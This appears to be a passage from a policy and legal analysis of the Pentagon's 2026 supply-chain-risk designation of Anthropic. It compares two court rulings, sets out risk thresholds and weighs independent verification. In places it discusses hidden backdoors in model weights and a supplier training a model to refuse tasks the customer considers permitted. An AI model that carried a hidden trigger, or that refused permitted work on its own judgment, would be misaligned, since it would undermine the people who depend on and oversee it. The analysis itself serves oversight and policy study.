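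This is dependence, and a country can measure it without uncovering any secrets. It can count the spare parts in its own warehouses, test how long it can keep its aircraft flying with the logistics system disconnected, and find out who can rewrite the mission data. Dependence can do as much harm as a kill switch, but the harm builds slowly and visibly, which leaves time to prepare. In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested that a country could "jailbreak" the aircraft's software like a phone. He didn't show how, and the country would still need a supply of spare parts.

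Allied governments drew different conclusions from the same facts. Canada began reviewing its planned purchase in March 2025, while Denmark decided that October to buy 16 more aircraft. Both had to judge how likely Washington was to cut them off, which they could not have learned by inspecting the aircraft.

An installed copy of Claude depends less on its supplier than an F-35 does. The computers it runs on wear out and need spare parts, but the weights don't. Losing access to Anthropic's next model would therefore be more like flying F-35s with ageing mission data than having the fleet grounded.

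### From code and chips to model weights

Much of an AI system is ordinary software, and the methods from Banbury apply to it directly. Engineers can read the source code of the program that loads the weights, the monitor that scores prompts and the contractor's application around them. They can also rebuild each one and compare it with the installed version. They would probably find many vulnerabilities. Few of those would be evidence against the supplier, but fixing them would make the system harder for anyone to attack.

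A model's weights have no source code. The nearest equivalents are the training data, the training program and the record of how the supplier used them. The inspectors of Huawei's software struggled to repeat a build that should have been routine, and repeating the training of a large model would be far harder. The oversight board wrote that proving a binary was built from particular source code gives no assurance about its quality or security. The same is true of proving that weights were produced from particular training data.

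Inspectors of ordinary products know what a fault looks like, unlike inspectors of model weights. Programmers have lists of unsafe functions, and a cryptographer can show that a cipher takes far less work to break than it should. The Crypto AG case is therefore a worrying precedent for model backdoors. The company's machines escaped exposure for decades, even though experts had standards for judging them and the customers were foreign governments with their own codebreakers and strong reasons to look for flaws.

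Inspections also have to be repeated. The British government wanted the centre to examine every relevant Huawei product at least once every two years, and the board warned that a single good build would not justify long-term confidence. AI suppliers replace their models every few months. Findings about one version might carry over to the next if the supplier trains both by the same well-documented process, but the board refused to assume that findings would carry over at Huawei because development varied so much between its product groups.

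The evaluation centre is still the most useful precedent for the Pentagon, because it addresses Harlow's complaint that a customer can't see how a product works inside. Anthropic could host a similar centre and keep the weights on its own premises. Cleared staff would choose their own tests, and an outside auditor would check their independence. The British experience suggests that such a centre also needs the power to make the supplier act on its findings. In 2016 the centre's staff described many of the faults in Huawei's development process, and Huawei rejected the findings. In 2019 the board concluded that the same faults remained across the company's product lines.

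## Who decides, and how much proof is required

In Britain, inspectors examined Huawei's equipment and ministers then decided whether to ban it. Under American law, the head of the agency that buys a product decides whether to exclude its supplier, so Hegseth made that decision about Anthropic while his own department was its customer. A court can overturn his decision if he broke the law, but judges don't test the product. Neither of the courts that heard Anthropic's case decided whether Claude was safe for military use.

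### What the two statutes require

Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (Armed Forces) dates from a 2011 defence act. Section 4713 of Title 41 (Public Contracts) comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both concern "the risk that" somebody will interfere with a system, and neither sets a figure for how likely the interference must be.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
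|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The secretaries of defense, the army, the navy and the air force | The head of any executive agency |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Acts that count | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect on the product | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function, use or operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function, use or operation, or the information on it |
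| Products covered | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons, and information technology bought for them | Nearly all information technology and telecoms equipment, including cloud services |
| Consultation | Procurement or other relevant officials | A joint recommendation from the chief acquisition and information officers, who must find a "significant" risk, and advice from the chief information security officer |
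| Warning to the supplier | None | Notice and 30 days to reply, which the agency may delay in an urgent case |
| Lesser measures | A written finding that none is reasonably available, with an explanation to Congress | The same |

Section 4713 covers far more products and suppliers, but also gives the supplier more protection. An agency head who declares an urgent national security interest may act first, but must give notice and consider the supplier's reply as soon as practicable afterwards. The supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, which must set aside a decision that is arbitrary, unconstitutional or beyond the agency's powers. No other court may review action under Section 4713, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

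Section 3252 lets a secretary keep the reasons for an exclusion secret, and federal courts can't review the use of that power. A standard clause in defence procurement, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), warns bidders that the government may consider both public and non-public information. Hegseth could therefore have relied on secret intelligence about Anthropic, but the government defended this designation using only public papers.

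### The California judgment

In its August order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Section 3252 did not cover what Anthropic had done. Judge Lin read the definition as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", not openly stated positions on contract terms. She cited a 2010 Senate report about malicious code and counterfeit parts, and 2012 Pentagon instructions that described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

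Michael's memorandum claimed that Anthropic's restrictive contract terms were enough to meet the definition. In court, the government argued instead that the company's hostile public statements and the executive's question about an operation raised the risk that it would commit sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin found nothing to support that inference. She wrote that a vendor doesn't become a potential adversary because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". If a secretary could designate any company he found too difficult to trust, the limits Congress wrote into the statute would have no effect.

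The government replied that predicting supply chain risk is the department's speciality, so the court should give it the greatest deference. Lin accepted that courts owe officials deference on national security, but held that even the greatest deference could not justify upholding a finding with no articulable basis.

The department had also broken its own procedure, since Michael was the wrong official to assess the risk and it gave Congress no discussion of lesser measures. The government called these errors harmless, but under the rule Lin applied, an error is harmless only if it clearly did not affect the procedure or the result. Hegseth was plainly committed to his decision, but Lin would not assume that fuller information could never have changed his mind.

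Lin's finding of retaliation rests on the First Amendment, which forbids the government from punishing a company for its public speech. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary speaker, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without the speech. It said that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. Lin disagreed, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years without calling them a security risk.

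The government's best point was that it kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements, which would be odd if his statements were the problem. Lin concluded that officials were pursuing a quiet deal and a public punishment at the same time. Her reading fits Hegseth's post of 27 February, which attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", although an official can be both angry with a company and worried about its product.

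Courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it uses its power over the public. Lin held that Trump and Hegseth had gone well beyond a customer's choice of what to buy, and that Anthropic would have won even under the test more lenient to the government. Hegseth had ordered every military contractor to stop all business with the company. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this and asked Lin to assume that he hadn't meant what he wrote.

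Lin also held that Anthropic, as an American company with substantial federal business, was entitled to notice and a chance to reply before the measures took effect. She saw no emergency, since the department decides when to install a new model. She found the designation arbitrary because the official explanation did not match the evidence of how officials had made the decision. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The judgment still allowed the Pentagon to end its contracts with the company lawfully.

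### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April, the D.C. Circuit considered only whether to suspend the Section 4713 designation during the case. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, the judges wrote that they did "not broach the merits" and accepted that Anthropic would suffer losses it could not later recover from the government. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that they weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

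The September ruling reached the merits, and it depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's rehearing petition, which The Vanguard USA quoted. On that reading, a supplier manipulates a model whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas called such manipulation by Anthropic a "certainty", not just a risk.

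Anthropic argued that Congress meant malicious conduct, because the definition begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the specific words before it. According to The National Law Review, the majority answered that "manipulate" doesn't always imply bad intent. The phrase "extract data" also supports the government's reading, since a supplier can collect data for innocent reasons such as fixing faults. So does the change in wording from the older statute, where Congress wrote "an adversary", to "any person" in 2018.

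The reading is still very broad. Every software company decides how its software works, and every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Section 4713 would cover them all if it did not also require that exclusion be necessary and that no lesser measure be reasonably available. A court that accepts the widest definition therefore needs to check those two findings closely.

The majority did not need the abandoned kill-switch claim, because Anthropic trains Claude before delivery and will train the next version too. According to ETV Bharat, Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. He cited past refusals and the dispute about an overseas operation as evidence that the fear was realistic. The D.C. Circuit's opinion also quotes Amodei's account of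 training that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". That account helps the government, because a model trained on broad values may refuse tasks that nobody listed in advance.

According to the petition, the majority excused the procedural shortfalls because an earlier chance to reply "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because the more stubborn an official is, the easier it is to call his failure to listen harmless. The government can answer that Section 4713 allows a late hearing in urgent cases, and the majority found that Anthropic got a fair one. On speech, the judges held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

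Judge Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no malice in Michael's memorandum. That remark shows her doubts at the time but doesn't establish the legal grounds for her dissent. Her colleagues were more concerned about the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box". Anthropic cites Henderson's dissent in its petition for a rehearing.

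### Why the results differ

The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the California judgment, ETV Bharat reported. That is fair on the definitions, because a supplier that openly trains a model to refuse some tasks can fall outside Section 3252, which requires an adversary, and inside Section 4713, which doesn't. The definitions therefore don't force a choice between the two rulings, but the courts ruled on more than the definitions.

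The two courts also had different evidence. Anthropic's case before Lin challenged the posts by Trump and Hegseth, and their angry language counted heavily against the government. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the formal designation under Section 4713. It seems to have had more information about the disputed operation than the California court, whose record gave few details. RedState reported that Anthropic had supplied press reports identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

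The rest of the disagreement is about deference. Both statutes use the same words to require a finding on lesser measures, yet Lin rejected Hegseth's finding as boilerplate and the D.C. Circuit upheld the one he made under Section 4713. The courts also drew opposite conclusions from Hegseth's determination, with Lin thinking that a proper process might still have changed his mind and the D.C. Circuit majority sure that it would not have. They disagreed about retaliation too, although both were applying the same Constitution. The majority thought the government was acting as a customer insisting on a contract term, while Lin thought it was punishing a critic.

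### How likely sabotage has to be

A government can exclude a supplier without proving its case beyond reasonable doubt, as a prosecutor must, or showing that its claim is more likely true than not, as the claimant must in most civil trials. To overturn the decision in court, the supplier has to show that the official could not reasonably have reached it on the evidence he had. The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion that Claude posed a risk, while Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage.

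Some version of this lower standard is sensible. Nobody would keep a component in a missile system until its failure became more likely than not. Suppose that replacing a supplier would do the military 2 units of harm, through expense and disruption, and that successful sabotage would do 200. Excluding the supplier then seems worthwhile once the chance of sabotage exceeds 1 percent, because 1 percent of 200 is 2.

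This leaves out the replacement, which could also be sabotaged. If the chance of sabotage is *p* with the present supplier and *r* with the next one, exclusion reduces the expected loss by (*p* − *r*) × 200 units. That outweighs the 2 units lost through exclusion only if *p* exceeds *r* by more than one percentage point. A military that swaps a 3 percent risk for a 2.5 percent risk loses 2 units to reduce its expected loss by 1. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its argument that *p* exceeds *r* depended entirely on its distrust of Anthropic.

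Lesser measures, such as extra checks on each new version, change the result again. Suppose the risk of sabotage is 3 percent with the present supplier and 0.5 percent with the replacement, and that the checks would cost 0.5 units and prevent 80 percent of sabotage.

| Choice | Cost of the measure | Expected cost of sabotage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the supplier without extra checks | 0 | 3% × 200 = 6 | 6 |
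| Replace the supplier | 2 | 0.5% × 200 = 1 | 3 |
| Keep the supplier and add checks | 0.5 | 0.6% × 200 = 1.2 | 1.7 |

Here exclusion is much better than doing nothing, but worse than checking. If the checks were less effective or the suspicion much stronger, exclusion would be the best option. Nobody knows the true figures for Claude. Writing down even rough numbers is still useful because the official then has to say what the alternative is, and both statutes already require him to consider one.

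### The case for a low threshold

In April, the D.C. Circuit gave a lot of weight to the argument that a military at war may not get a second chance if a system fails, and that judges know less than commanders about how much harm a failure would do. The counterargument is that war also makes it riskier to replace a tool that works, because a new model has its own errors and staff have to learn them while operations continue.

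The opacity of AI models is also a reason to act early, because a government that waits for proof of a hidden trigger may not get it until the trigger has gone off. Courts accepted similar reasoning about antivirus software in Kaspersky's case. But Kaspersky was subject to the demands of a hostile government, whereas every large language model is opaque. Opacity can therefore justify strict rules for all suppliers more easily than the exclusion of one.

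Dependence gives the government another reason not to wait. Each new system built on Claude makes a later break more expensive, so a department with doubts does better to leave early. Thayer, whose think tank backed the government in the D.C. Circuit, wrote that a supplier can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He agreed with Lin, however, that invoking national security shouldn't be enough to end judicial review. His argument justifies choosing a supplier that accepts the department's terms, but it doesn't show that the supplier that refused them might commit sabotage. The department could also have reduced its dependence by keeping a second supplier ready.

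### The case for a high threshold

A mistaken designation does lasting damage. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, and even a later win in court would not bring that money back. The military also loses if it gives up a good model for no reason. A company has no right to defence contracts, but a public finding that it is a security risk goes further than a decision to buy elsewhere.

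A low threshold also makes it easier for officials to punish a supplier they dislike. Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, supported the rehearing petition. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* lists what they think a legitimate determination needs: a specific threat, an assessment of its consequences, a comparison of alternatives, and written reasons before anyone acts. This is close to what the statutes already require. A government could still act on a small risk if someone could describe it.

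The same officials warned that AI companies would stop building safeguards if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". That would also harm the Pentagon, because a model that refuses nothing is easier for an intruder to misuse. The effect may be smaller than they suggest, because companies also build safeguards for their civilian customers.

The broadest objection is that nearly every supplier would fail the D.C. Circuit's test. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". CCIA, a trade body for technology companies, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Its members sell to the government, so they have an interest in a narrow reading of the law. Before the ruling, employees of OpenAI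 and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, although their employers stood to gain Anthropic's contracts.

The text of Section 4713 gives this objection some support. It does not let an agency exclude an otherwise qualified supplier solely because it is foreign-owned. Foreign ownership seems at least as good a reason for suspicion as a public quarrel over contract terms, so Congress probably did not intend such a quarrel to be enough by itself.

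In its answer of 18 November, the government told the full court that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, Foretek reported. If the ruling depends on unusual facts, such as past refusals and a dispute during an operation, other suppliers have less to fear. That is a reasonable defence of the outcome, but it is hard to apply to the definition, because a court that reads "manipulate" as "arrange" for Anthropic must read it the same way for everyone else. A brief opposing the rehearing instead cited Anthropic's own warnings about the threats that advanced AI poses (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*), but those warnings are about frontier models in general, including the ones that would replace Claude.

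Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. If the court does rehear the case, it could keep the result but narrow the definition.

Both arguments have merit, and a sensible rule would match the proof required to the severity of the measure. An official should need very little evidence to hold back an update for a month. Excluding a supplier from one weapons system should require a specific concern that testing could not settle. Excluding it from all the department's work, with a public label attached, should require evidence that this supplier is more dangerous than its likely replacement.

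### Who could check the claim independently

An independent verifier would need to see the classified system, understand language models and have nothing to gain from the answer. No American institution clearly meets all three conditions.

| Verifier | Access | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Broad access to the department's papers and staff; can subpoena documents from companies | Strong on investigations, weaker on models | Separate from the negotiators, but the president can dismiss the holder |
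| Congressional committees | Notices, secret briefings and subpoenas | Few engineers | Independent of the Pentagon, but partisan |
| Cleared laboratories | Can work on classified systems if the department agrees | Strong on testing and computing | Depend on government money |
| The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Needs the Pentagon's consent to test Claude Gov | Strong on comparing models | Part of the Commerce Department |
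| Courts | The papers that the parties file, including secret ones | Little, unless experts help | High, since federal judges serve for life |
| Allied governments | Their own copies and commercial versions; Claude Gov only by invitation | Strong in Britain's AI Security Institute | Outside US politics, but dependent on the United States for intelligence and arms |

The inspector general is best placed to find out what officials knew, because a supplier can't search the department's files. The defence secretary can block some inquiries into operations or intelligence, though he must tell Congress when he does. This power is a weakness when the secretary is the accuser.

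Congress should have learned about this case early. Section 4713 requires an agency head to notify thirteen committees and the party leaders of a determination, and to include a discussion of the lesser measures considered. Just Security warned that congressional overseers should not take lightly the use of Section 3252 to settle an ideological dispute. The letters to Congress in the California case were incomplete, though a committee could still ask for the missing information. The government argued that the omissions were harmless because Congress had not asked for more. Lin answered that nobody could know what the committees would have done with the information they were supposed to receive.

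The technical bodies are less independent than they look. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic after Trump's post. Offices of the Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, removed Anthropic's products in the same weeks. A laboratory director would know what result the president had already announced, though these actions don't reflect on the honesty of the bodies' scientists.

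Courts are the most independent decision-makers, but they usually review an agency's reasons rather than examine the technology. If the government had sent an engineer to contradict Anthropic's account of how Claude works, Judge Lin would have had no laboratory of her own to test the competing accounts.

The best arrangement would probably divide the work among several bodies. The inspector general could obtain the documents and commission a cleared laboratory to examine the deployed system, paying it the same whatever it finds. Anthropic would have to agree to an inspection of the weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could run identical tasks on Claude and its competitors, and a British team could repeat the unclassified part. An allied government that buys the same model has its own reason to want a correct answer, and it would notice if the American figures looked wrong.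 Both sides should agree on the questions and the pass marks beforehand. The inspector general could then report to the committees in secret and publish which claims the evidence supports.

### Measures short of exclusion

Both statutes give agencies narrower options than a ban on a company. An agency can set a qualification standard for supply chain risk, or score that risk when comparing bids, and exclude any supplier that falls short. For AI, an agency could require every supplier to hand over test results and records of how it made each version before it can win a contract. Both Anthropic and the company that replaced it would have to meet that requirement. Under Section 4713, an agency can also limit its decision to a single purchase or a class of purchases, so the department could have excluded Claude from weapons systems and still allowed it in offices.

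The right measure depends on what the inspectors find. If they find a way for the supplier to reach the running system, the department should close it and can then keep using the model. If they document a refusal of permitted work, the department should have a written list of the limits and use another tool for those tasks. If it can't accept a limit at all, it can let the contract end and buy elsewhere, as it was always free to do. The disagreement over autonomous weapons and surveillance is a case of this kind, because Anthropic stated both limits openly.

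Distrust without a technical finding is harder to deal with. The department could keep an inspected version of Claude in service, delay new versions until outside testers have examined them, and have people or a second model check the results that matter most. It could also limit Claude to work that staff can easily verify. These steps take time and may leave the military with an older model than its enemies have. If officials judge these drawbacks too serious, they have an argument for exclusion, but they need to write the comparison down.

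Under either statute, evidence of deliberate sabotage by a supplier would justify immediately excluding it from every sensitive system. An unexplained backdoor would justify removing the affected version at once, and whether to keep the supplier should then depend on who planted the backdoor. If it was an outsider, the supplier may deserve another chance after it repairs its controls.

The exclusion need not be permanent. Section 4713 requires the head of an agency to review every determination once a year and promptly change the resulting measures where appropriate. Hegseth signed his determination on 3 March 2026, so the first review should come by March 2027, however the D.C. Circuit rules on the petition.
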